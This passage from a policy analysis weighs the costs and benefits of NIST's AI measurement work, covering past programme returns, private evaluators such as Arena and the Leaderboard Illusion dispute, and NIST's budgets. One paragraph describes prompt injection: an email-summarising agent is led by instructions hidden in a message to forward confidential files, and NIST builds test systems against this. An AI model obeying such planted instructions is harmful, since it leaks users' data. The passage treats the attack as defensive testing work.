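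Both points can be true, because much of the value of an encryption standard comes from everyone using the same one. Two companies with different algorithms can't read each other's messages, even if both algorithms are secure. NIST's main contribution may have been to get everyone to agree sooner. Suppose a common standard is worth $10 billion a year and industry would have settled on one three years later without NIST. The programme's benefit would then be $30 billion, rather than the $200 billion we would get by assuming there would have been no standard for 20 years.

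In a monograph that extends the study, NIST (2020) falls back on the general argument that markets invest too little in research. The size of the ratio depends on how long industry would have taken to agree on an algorithm, which that argument can't establish.

The programme that Leech and colleagues assessed also included two schemes for checking that products use the encryption correctly, so the ratios cover a documentary standard together with its conformity assessment. A buyer needs both, since a strong algorithm is of little use in a product that applies it badly. The ratios can't show what the testing would have been worth alone.

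### The UK's estimate for its whole measurement system

Most of the American ratios are for individual programmes. In March 2026 Qureshi and colleagues published an estimate for the UK's entire National Measurement System, which avoids selecting only the successful programmes. They estimated that each £1 of government spending produced an average of £12.79 in net social value, and that each additional £1 produced £8.04.

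These figures measure social value, which here means benefits minus costs. If government spending were the only cost, £12.79 would correspond to a benefit-cost ratio of 13.79, so the British and American figures are not directly comparable. The estimate comes from economists at the National Physical Laboratory, which receives much of the money.

Part of it rests on a model of how factories test their products. A machine can go wrong without anyone noticing, so the factory has to test its output periodically. If it tests too rarely, a faulty machine can go on making bad products for months. If it tests too often, it spends more on testing and has more chances to reject good products by mistake (a Type I error). In the model, output per worker is highest when the factory tests every 9 to 10 months.

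Less accurate calibration leads to more false rejections, which lower output per worker. The cost of the two-thirds increase predicted without the national laboratories depends on the value of the items rejected. At the rates in the earlier example, 6 and 10 in 100,000, a manufacturer that tests a million items a year would wrongly reject 40 more of them. It would lose £400 a year if the items were £10 bolts, and £400,000 if they were £10,000 aircraft parts. An estimate for the whole economy therefore needs good data on which industries wrongly reject items and what those items are worth.

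The other part of the estimate concerns innovation. In a 2023 survey, 920 firms that work with the national laboratories attributed £500 million of sales to innovations they said would have failed without the laboratories. As with TREC, these are the users' own judgements. Sales also overstate the benefit to society, because the firms spent money making the products and may have taken some of the sales from competitors.

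Qureshi and colleagues also compare firms' survival. About 0.6% of regularly supported firms close each year, compared with 5% of all UK businesses. But firms that seek help from a measurement laboratory are probably already stronger than average. Among firms matched to resemble the supported ones, about 2% close each year, which reduces the apparent advantage from 4.4 percentage points to about 1.4. Some of the remaining gap could come from differences that are hard to match, such as the quality of their managers.

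The marginal figure matters more than the average for deciding the size of the budget. If the government added £10 million, the marginal figure implies a net gain of about £80 million. Using the average would overstate the gain at £128 million.

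## What private evaluators already supply

A public AI test adds little if buyers can already get the same information from a private one. Companies and non-profits now rank most of the leading models soon after release, and much of this information is free. Investors valued one of these companies, Arena, at $3.1 billion in October 2026.

### Who pays for the tests

| Evaluator | Who pays | What the public gets |
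|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute | Mainly donors | A combined index of many benchmarks |
| MLCommons, an industry consortium | Its members | Speed tests for AI hardware and safety tests for chatbots |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers, including AI developers | A combined index and shortened reports |
| Arena, formerly LMArena | Developers and businesses that buy evaluations | Rankings based on users' votes |
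| Scale AI | Developers, businesses and governments | Rankings from tests with hidden questions |
| AI developers | Themselves | The scores they choose to publish |

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both reduce many benchmarks to one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula much like the one in NIST's mixed models, except that it assigns a difficulty to each benchmark instead of each question. Epoch can therefore compare a model tested only on easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard ones, as long as other models were tested on both kinds. Artificial Analysis instead averages benchmark scores. Version 4.0 of its index averaged ten benchmarks and replaced some saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. An average is easier to understand, but scores from before and after such a change are not comparable.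 Neither number shows how a model's performance varies between tasks, which matters to a hospital that only wants to transcribe speech.

Artificial Analysis earns money by selling subscriptions to the full versions of reports that non-subscribers see only in part. Subscriptions started at $3,000 a quarter, according to a report by Artificial Analysis (2025).

Developers' own tests are the fastest because developers can run them before release, but outsiders may not get the same results. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran a programming benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the test set-up, which Reiter accepts might be justifiable, but the change made OpenAI's score useless for comparing o1 with other systems.

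### What the revenue shows

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and became a company in April 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). It began selling evaluations that September. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $30 million by January 2026, and Arena put it at $100 million by June. Its January valuation was nearly triple that of May 2025 (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The October round raised another $200 million (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

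Scale AI is larger. The market-research firm Sacra, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, puts Scale's annualised revenue at $1.5 billion and its implied valuation at $29 billion when Meta invested in June 2025. Scale also sells data for training AI, so its revenue is a poor measure of the demand for evaluation.

These figures show that developers will pay a lot to have their models tested. But Arena charges for private evaluations and gives its public ranking away, so the figures don't show that the market supplies enough shared measurement. The ranking attracts users, and Arena sells their votes and conversations to developers. This gets around part of the free-rider problem, since nobody has to pay to read the ranking.

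But Arena has the most reason to measure what its customers want to know. Sacra notes that Arena's income depends on how actively AI laboratories test and release models. A school that reads the free ranking isn't a customer, and Arena can't learn from its votes or revenue how much the school would value a test of tutoring software.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

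1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Voters prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. A 50-point lead corresponds to 57%, and a 10-point lead to just over 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated how developers privately tested models on the public ranking then called Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 pairings from the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, plus 16 more from Meta on a separate ranking for image tasks. Developers learned each variant's score privately, and Arena published scores only for models that developers released.

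This procedure inflates scores even if all of a developer's variants are equally good, because their measured scores differ by chance and the developer can publish the highest one. The table gives the average inflation in points, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
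| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Suppose one developer's variants are all 20 points worse than a competitor's only model. With 1,000 votes per model, a single variant would rank above the competitor about 10% of the time. If the developer tested 27 variants and published the best score, that score would beat the competitor's more than half the time.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The published intervals give z-scores of about 1.1 for the identical copies and 2.2 for the different versions. Chance easily explains the first gap, as expected for identical copies, while the second is probably a real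 difference.

### Arena's reply

Arena responded that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals and so gave no evidence of a problem. We would expect identical models to have overlapping intervals, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues now report a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although one of the paper's summary boxes still gives an earlier figure of 100 points for ten. Arena's own simulation gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the larger figure depended entirely on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the variants' scores would vary.

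The objection is largely right. For a developer to gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, the variants' scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6. So only about 3 of the 50 points would come from luck, and the rest would come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

Arena argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model, and that new votes after release remove the part of a model's score that came from luck. Both points are reasonable, but if one developer can try 27 variants and another only one, the ranking partly measures how much testing each developer did. The model that voters like best may also be the wrong one for a buyer. In April 2025 Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental Llama 4 model that it had tuned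 for conversation. The version people could download was different and later ranked much lower.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, which they took as a sign that only some developers knew about the option. Arena promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, so its earlier policy had probably not made this clear.

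Developers gained data as well as scores from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the test prompts, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The result therefore doesn't show how far a model would rise in the live ranking, but it is good evidence that developers can tune a model to this kind of test.

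*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and Arena has since adopted some of its recommendations. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels a score from private testing "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. It also publishes a list of retired models and removes a model from the ranking if the released version differs from the one it tested early. But developers can still test many variants privately, and Arena doesn't publish the scores of those they abandon. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and strictly limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

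The new votes correct for luck but not for the harder problem, which is that a developer can tune a model to the preferences of Arena's voters.

### Influence over what a benchmark contains

A developer can also improve its position by changing the test. Esposito and Zhang add this to their model with a formula for the weight of each test item:

new weight = original weight + λ × effort × advantage.

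Effort is how hard a company tries to influence the benchmark, advantage is how much the item favours that company, and λ is how easily outsiders can influence the benchmark's design. According to Proposition 5 of the paper, companies have more incentive to influence the benchmark when λ is higher and when the rewards for a high score are greater.

A small change in how test scores are weighted can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 90% on programming and 60% on documents, while another scores 75% and 80%. With equal weights, the second system wins by 77.5 to 75. If programming counts for 60% of the total, the first wins by 78 to 77, although neither system has changed and the grading contains no errors.

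The proposition follows from the model's assumptions, and Esposito and Zhang do not estimate λ. The rewards are easier to see. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment were being judged by Arena scores. An evaluator that depends on a few large customers has a reason to listen when they complain about its choice of tasks, though that doesn't mean any evaluator has changed a test to please a customer.

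Non-profits can have similar conflicts. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a maths benchmark that Epoch AI built, and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch didn't make this clear when it first released the benchmark. Scale AI has a more lasting conflict, because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and also develops models that Scale might test.

Public bodies are also subject to influence. NIST's AI centre has the task of promoting American interests, so outsiders have reason to check its comparisons of American and Chinese models. A public evaluator lowers λ only if it has rules for choosing tasks and sticks to them when a powerful developer objects.

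### What private evaluators do well

Private evaluators are fast and reach far more users than NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which has barely begun. By June 2026 Arena had collected 82 million votes and had more than 10 million monthly users. Private companies can also hire technical staff without waiting for a government budget, and a good test doesn't always need a large staff. Design Arena, an Arena competitor, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026 and has about ten employees, according to Sacra.

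Private evaluators also replace tests quickly. Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index in October 2026, giving more weight to private tests, according to its company profile on the job site Simplify. This suggests that private companies, not only governments, can supply sealed test data.

Competing measures give buyers some protection. If a model ranks second on Arena but tenth on an index of programming and document tasks, a buyer has a reason to ask why. Competition also exposes mistakes. Cohere's researchers had a commercial interest in showing that Arena treated smaller developers unfairly, but their work still led to better rules for everyone.

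Private evaluators also have a reason to protect their reputations, because developers gain little from a good score that nobody believes. But this gives evaluators a reason to be careful only when the people who use their scores can detect mistakes. Credit-rating agencies depended on their reputations too, but they were paid by the companies that issued the securities they rated, and before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

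### What is left for a public body

Another public leaderboard would probably add little to general comparisons of chatbots. It would mostly repeat what Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Arena already publish for free, and it might draw users and funding from them.

There is a stronger case for keeping sealed data with an organisation that sells nothing to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes any evaluator that hides part of its process as private, including Arena and Scale. Outsiders have to trust such an evaluator, which is harder when it sells services to the companies it tests. Arena also shares conversations from its tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve those models, which makes the data unsuitable as a sealed test. Hospitals and government agencies may also be more willing to lend private records to a public laboratory than to a company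 that trades in data.

Private evaluation is already partly open. Arena has published the code for its rankings and some of its data, so outsiders can repeat part of the calculation. It can't release everything without giving away its product. A public laboratory has no product to protect, and its methods would remain available if a private evaluator closed or a developer bought it.

Private groups can bring competitors together too, as governments do. MLCommons has persuaded rival chip makers to run the same speed tests and check one another's results. A public body would add more by bringing together the scattered buyers who are missing from such groups and helping them agree on what counts as an error.

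Legal standing is the hardest thing for a private ranking to get on its own. The Texas law names NIST, and the arrangement between national metrology institutes covers only designated institutes. A private laboratory can get similar standing through accreditation, so the government doesn't have to run every test.

### A benchmark made by both

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring people together, while Scale contributed staff and experience in building tests. Experts compiled 600 questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. The test data are sealed.

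The best models scored about 67% on the benchmark and models in general about 50%, so it was far from saturated when it came out. It covers national security, so part of its benefit falls outside an economic case that sets aside catastrophic risk. But the same arrangement could produce a test of medical transcription or insurance claims, and Scale says it could repeat the process in any field the government chooses.

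The partners worked under a cooperative research agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner. This keeps the public cost low, but a company will join only if it expects to gain something, such as experience, publicity or later contracts. Perhaps no company would volunteer to build a test for small schools on those terms, in which case NIST would have to pay for one.

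The partnership was announced in February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark appeared. Some of that time presumably went into setting up the partnership, so a second benchmark could be quicker. If later benchmarks take as long, the partners will have to choose subjects whose questions stay useful for years.

Scale's ties to Meta also matter for how such a test should work. A company could write the questions, but NIST could keep the final set, add questions the company has never seen, and run the models on its own computers. If one developer's models did unusually well on the company's questions but not on NIST's, that would suggest some of the company's questions had leaked.

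## Whether AI measurement pays for itself without catastrophic risk

Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. If the value of averting a catastrophe is excluded, ordinary benefits such as better purchases and less duplicated testing must be worth at least that much to justify the spending.

### What the United States spends

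The $55 million comes from a statement that accompanied the spending law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement, which sets aside "no less than" that amount for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million for its AI centre, then called CAISI. The Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), directs agencies to treat the statement as a guide to allocating the money. The $45 million sometimes given as the budget for NIST's other AI work seems to be what remains after subtracting the centre's $10 million, not an amount that Congress set.

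NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly higher figures for 2026 and includes the White House's request for 2027. The last row of this table was calculated by subtraction.

| Millions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| All NIST work on AI | 56 | 73 |
| The AI centre | 11 | 27 |
| Everything else | 45 | 46 |

Nearly all of the increase would therefore go to the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's 2027 figure at $28 million, and the extra million is probably an adjustment for inflation.

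NIST sometimes spends its AI money after the year it receives it. It received $51 million in 2025 but committed only $38 million, and it expected to commit $70 million in 2026. The two commitments average $54 million, so $55 million is a reasonable yearly cost to use below.

Politicians disagree widely about how much the centre needs. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million for 2027, some of it for grants on the security of AI chips. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorise spending of $20 million a year until 2032 but not provide the money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor,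 Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody could yet know the right amount.

### Which work keeps its value

The table sorts NIST's AI work by how much of its value remains if we ignore catastrophic risk, and by how much of the work private organisations already do. Both judgements are inferences from the work's purpose.

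| Work | Value that survives | Private alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Guides to benchmark testing and statistics | Nearly all | Few |
| Sealed tests | Nearly all | Some |
| Documentary standards and the AI RMF | Nearly all | Some |
| A benchmark for tools that detect deepfakes | Nearly all | Few |
| Tests of how easily attackers can hijack AI agents | Most | Some |
| General tests of leading models | Most | Many |
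| Tests for help with biological and chemical weapons | Little | Some |

The deepfake benchmark is for forensic examiners, who may have to tell a court whether a video is genuine. NIST (2026) found that examiners had limited trust in existing tools, partly because nobody had benchmarked them. NIST planned to release a first kit of tools and data in September.

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, an agent that summarises a worker's email may open a message containing instructions to forward confidential files. NIST staff built an imitation office system with thousands of invented files to test for this, and published their improved testing code. They also measured how much effort an attacker needs to break into different models, because tests with a fixed list of attacks often make a model look safer than it is. Companies would want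 this information even if AI could never cause a catastrophe.

Even on the harsh assumption that all the AI centre's work loses its value when catastrophic risk is set aside, about 80% of NIST's 2026 AI budget would still pay for useful work, but only 63% of the 2027 request would. Setting that risk aside therefore matters more for the proposed increase than for the existing budget. The calculation below compares the remaining benefits with the full $55 million cost, which includes the weapons tests.

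### How many better purchases would cover the cost

In the earlier example of companies choosing between two AI systems, a shared test was worth $60,000 to each company. At that value, about 920 purchases a year would cover $55 million. But buyers also learn from private rankings and their own trials. If public work causes only a quarter of the gain, it is worth $15,000 per purchase, and breaking even would take about 3,700 purchases a year.

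The general formula is

N = C/(V × p × k).

N is the number of purchases needed each year and C is the yearly cost. V is how much more the better system is worth to a buyer, p is the rise in the buyer's chance of choosing it, and k is the share of that rise that public work causes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Purchases needed in a favourable case | Purchases needed in an unfavourable case |
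|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (C) | $55 million | 2,500, at $38 million | 4,900, at $73 million |
| Value of the better choice (V) | $200,000 | 370, at $2 million | 37,000, at $20,000 |
| Rise in the chance of choosing it (p) | 30 points | 2,400, at 45 points | 22,000, at 5 points |
| Share due to public work (k) | 25% | 920, at 100% | 92,000, at 1% |

The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 6 million businesses with employees. To reach 3,700 purchases a year, about one business in 1,600 would have to use public measurement when choosing what to buy, which seems easy. To reach 92,000, about one in 65 would have to do so, each with $200,000 at stake.

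The cost matters least because we know it to within a factor of about two. The value of a better choice varies enormously between buyers, but the calculation uses only the total across all of them. With the starting values for p and k, that total has to reach $733 million a year for measurement to pay for itself. If American organisations spend $50 billion a year on AI systems, better choices have to be worth only about 1.5% of that spending. If k is 1% instead of 25%, they have to be worth 37%, which is hard to believe.

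Whether public AI measurement pays for itself depends on how much of the benefit is due to public work, which nobody has measured. That share is probably close to zero for another general ranking of chatbots and much higher for a medical transcription test with secret questions, which no company has built. NIST could estimate the share by listing 20 kinds of product that need a test, choosing ten at random to test first, and comparing how well buyers choose products in the two groups over the next year.

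Some costs also fall outside NIST's budget. If 1,000 organisations a year each spend $36,000 of staff time on the AI RMF, as in the earlier example, the total cost rises to $91 million and the number of purchases needed to about 6,100.

### Savings that do not depend on better choices

Public measurement can also pay for itself by saving work. If shared definitions and recordings halve the cost of a hospital's $50,000 test of an AI tool, the hospital saves $25,000 per test. A vendor that answers one common safety questionnaire instead of 200 different ones saves about $700,000.

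Suppose again that public work causes a quarter of each gain. The following mixture would cover the budget:

| Source of benefit | Number a year | Benefit due to public work |
|---|---|---|
| Better purchases | 1,500 | $22.5 million |
| Cheaper local tests | 2,000 | $12.5 million |
| Vendors with one questionnaire | 115 | $20.0 million |

The last row is the least certain, because the hospitals would first have to agree on a questionnaire. The savings in all three rows also depend on people using what NIST publishes.

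### Does independent testing make people use more AI?

Supporters of AI measurement often argue that it builds trust and that trust leads to adoption. The House Appropriations Committee calls the lack of clear standards "a barrier to AI adoption", but offers no data. According to GovCIO Media, Stevie Bergman of NIST's AI centre said in May 2026 that organisations need help to judge which system suits them. Bergman hears from many such organisations, but their saying they need help is weak evidence of what they would do if they got it.

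NIST has also held roundtables on what keeps healthcare, finance and education from adopting AI, and asked for examples of success and failure. The responses could help NIST choose what to test, but they can't show how much testing raises adoption, because people who attend a NIST event on barriers are likely to think barriers matter.

There is less evidence from observed behaviour, and it suggests a different conclusion. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people who saw accuracy labels chose better AI systems but did not hand over more of their decisions to AI. Government agencies also consult NIST's face recognition results when choosing which product to buy. Developers and subscribers pay private evaluators well for test results, though developers mostly do so to improve or advertise their models.

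More AI adoption is not always a benefit. If a test finds that a triage tool misses more urgent patients than nurses do alone, some hospitals will cancel their orders, which will reduce adoption but leave patients better off. A measurement agency that has to justify its budget by how much AI people use would have a reason to play down such results.

The break-even calculation counts only buyers who would have bought an AI system anyway, so it doesn't depend on the trust argument. If that argument is right, the total benefit is larger. For example, if public testing led 500 companies to adopt a useful system a year earlier, and each gained $40,000 in that year, the added benefit would be $20 million, more than a third of the budget. The company count and the gain per company are invented, and the experiment gives some reason to expect a smaller benefit.

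### Slow organisations and fast-changing models

Choosing a better system brings no benefit until the organisation starts using it. Suppose the better system's $200,000 advantage builds up evenly over a three-year contract. If a hospital needs a year to connect the software to its records, retrain its staff and change who checks the notes, the advantage falls to $133,000, and the number of purchases needed rises from 3,700 to 5,500.

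AI developers also overtake each other quickly. If the worse system catches up after a year, the better one is worth only $67,000 more, even to a hospital that can use it immediately, and breaking even takes 11,000 purchases. A hospital that needs a year to install the system gains nothing from choosing the better one, because the other has caught up by the time staff start using it.

This is a reason to doubt that ranking models helps slow-moving buyers much. Results about how to use AI should last longer. NIST is designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, partly to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. If one found that a factory gains from AI only when it also reorganises its inspections, that would probably still be true of the next model. A hospital that owns a good set of test recordings can also rerun them whenever a vendor releases an update.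 Public spending on reusable methods therefore helps slow organisations more than spending on identifying the current best model.

### Which past returns carry over

The median benefit-cost ratio in NIST's table of past studies is 8.5. Multiplying $55 million by that ratio to predict $468 million in benefits would be a mistake even if the studied programmes were typical, because many AI tests have shorter useful lives and more private competitors.

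Suppose a physical measurement method produces benefits of $10 million a year for 20 years. At a 7% discount rate, those benefits are worth $106 million today. An AI test with the same yearly benefit that is useful for only two years is worth $18 million. If the 20-year method has a benefit-cost ratio of 8.5, a two-year test that costs as much to develop has a ratio of about 1.5. If private evaluators would have supplied half of the benefit anyway, the ratio falls to 0.7, and the test's benefits are less than its cost. These adjustments are inferences, since the past studies did not cover AI tests of this kind.

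Statistical methods are more likely to match the older returns. The formula for a standard error remains useful when a developer releases a new model, and so does the practice of comparing two systems on the same questions. Documentary standards can last too, if they cover things like how to report uncertainty. The encryption standard's benefit-cost ratio depended on industry needing a single trusted choice. A common definition of a transcription error would bring a similar but far smaller benefit, because two hospitals with different definitions can still communicate.

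TREC's three-to-five-fold return is most relevant to sealed tests, because NIST supplied data that researchers could not get elsewhere. The closest match in AI would be medical or insurance records that private evaluators cannot get. General tests of leading models are more like TREC in its later years, when web search companies had far more data than NIST.

### What the next $16 million would buy

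The White House wants the centre to use $11 million of its increase for rapid tests of American and foreign models, including their security flaws and the threats they might pose to national security. Another $5 million would pay for evaluating leading models and publishing the results, with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST expects the following number of published reports on rapid tests:

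| Fiscal year | With the increase | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |

In 2027, the first year, the $16 million increase would fund four more reports, at about $4 million each. By 2029 it would fund seven, at $2.3 million each. These figures overstate the cost of a report, because the centre would also spend the money on other work, including tests whose results it keeps within the government. If public work is worth $15,000 for each purchase it improves, the increase would pay for itself by improving about 1,070 purchases a year, or 268 for each extra report in 2027.

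That is plausible for a report on a flaw that lets attackers steal customers' files from a widely used model, but less so for a report on general ability, because free private rankings appear sooner and cover more models. If public work caused 2% of the gain instead of 25%, each report would have to improve more than 3,300 purchases. Without catastrophic risk, the case for the increase is much weaker than the case for the methods work that makes up much of the existing budget. People who favour the increase mainly because of weapons or loss of control are relying on benefits that this calculation excludes.

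The AI centre's $16 million increase could instead go to NIST's fundamental and applied metrology, which the same request would cut by $53 million, about a fifth. Qureshi and colleagues estimated that an extra £1 for the UK's measurement system produced £8.04 in benefits after subtracting costs. If American metrology returned as much, $16 million spent there would produce about $145 million in total benefits. To match that, the AI centre's increase would have to improve about 9,700 purchases a year, rather than the 1,070 needed to break even. The British estimate may be too high, but matching even half that return would require improving far more purchases than breaking even would.

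### Taxes, fees or a consortium

Taxes are the best way to pay for methods, reference models and sealed data, because anyone can then use the results without paying. But taxes also discourage some work and investment. If raising $1 costs the economy about $1.25, as economists often assume, the $55 million costs $69 million, and the number of purchases needed rises from 3,700 to about 4,600. Tax funding also lets politicians set priorities. The White House's list includes whether a model avoids subjects that embarrass the Chinese government, but not whether it gets dates right. A school buying a history tutor might well want to know both, but it might care more about the dates.

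Charging for running tests works better than charging for access to the results. If developers submitted 200 models a year to NIST's sealed tests and paid $25,000 for each, they would contribute $5 million, or 9% of the budget. But a fee would give a leading developer one more reason not to take part. NIST could waive the fee for small companies and charge more for repeat submissions to discourage developers from entering many versions of the same model.

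An industry consortium could raise more. NIST's AI Consortium has more than 290 member organisations, and if each paid $50,000 a year, they would raise $14.5 million, about a quarter of the budget. Large developers could easily afford more but would expect some influence in return. NIST could limit that influence by accepting their money only for a common fund and letting hospitals, schools and other buyers vote on which tests to build. Members could also contribute records and staff time instead of cash. A hospital with little money to spare but thousands of scans with confirmed diagnoses may help more by sharing the scans.
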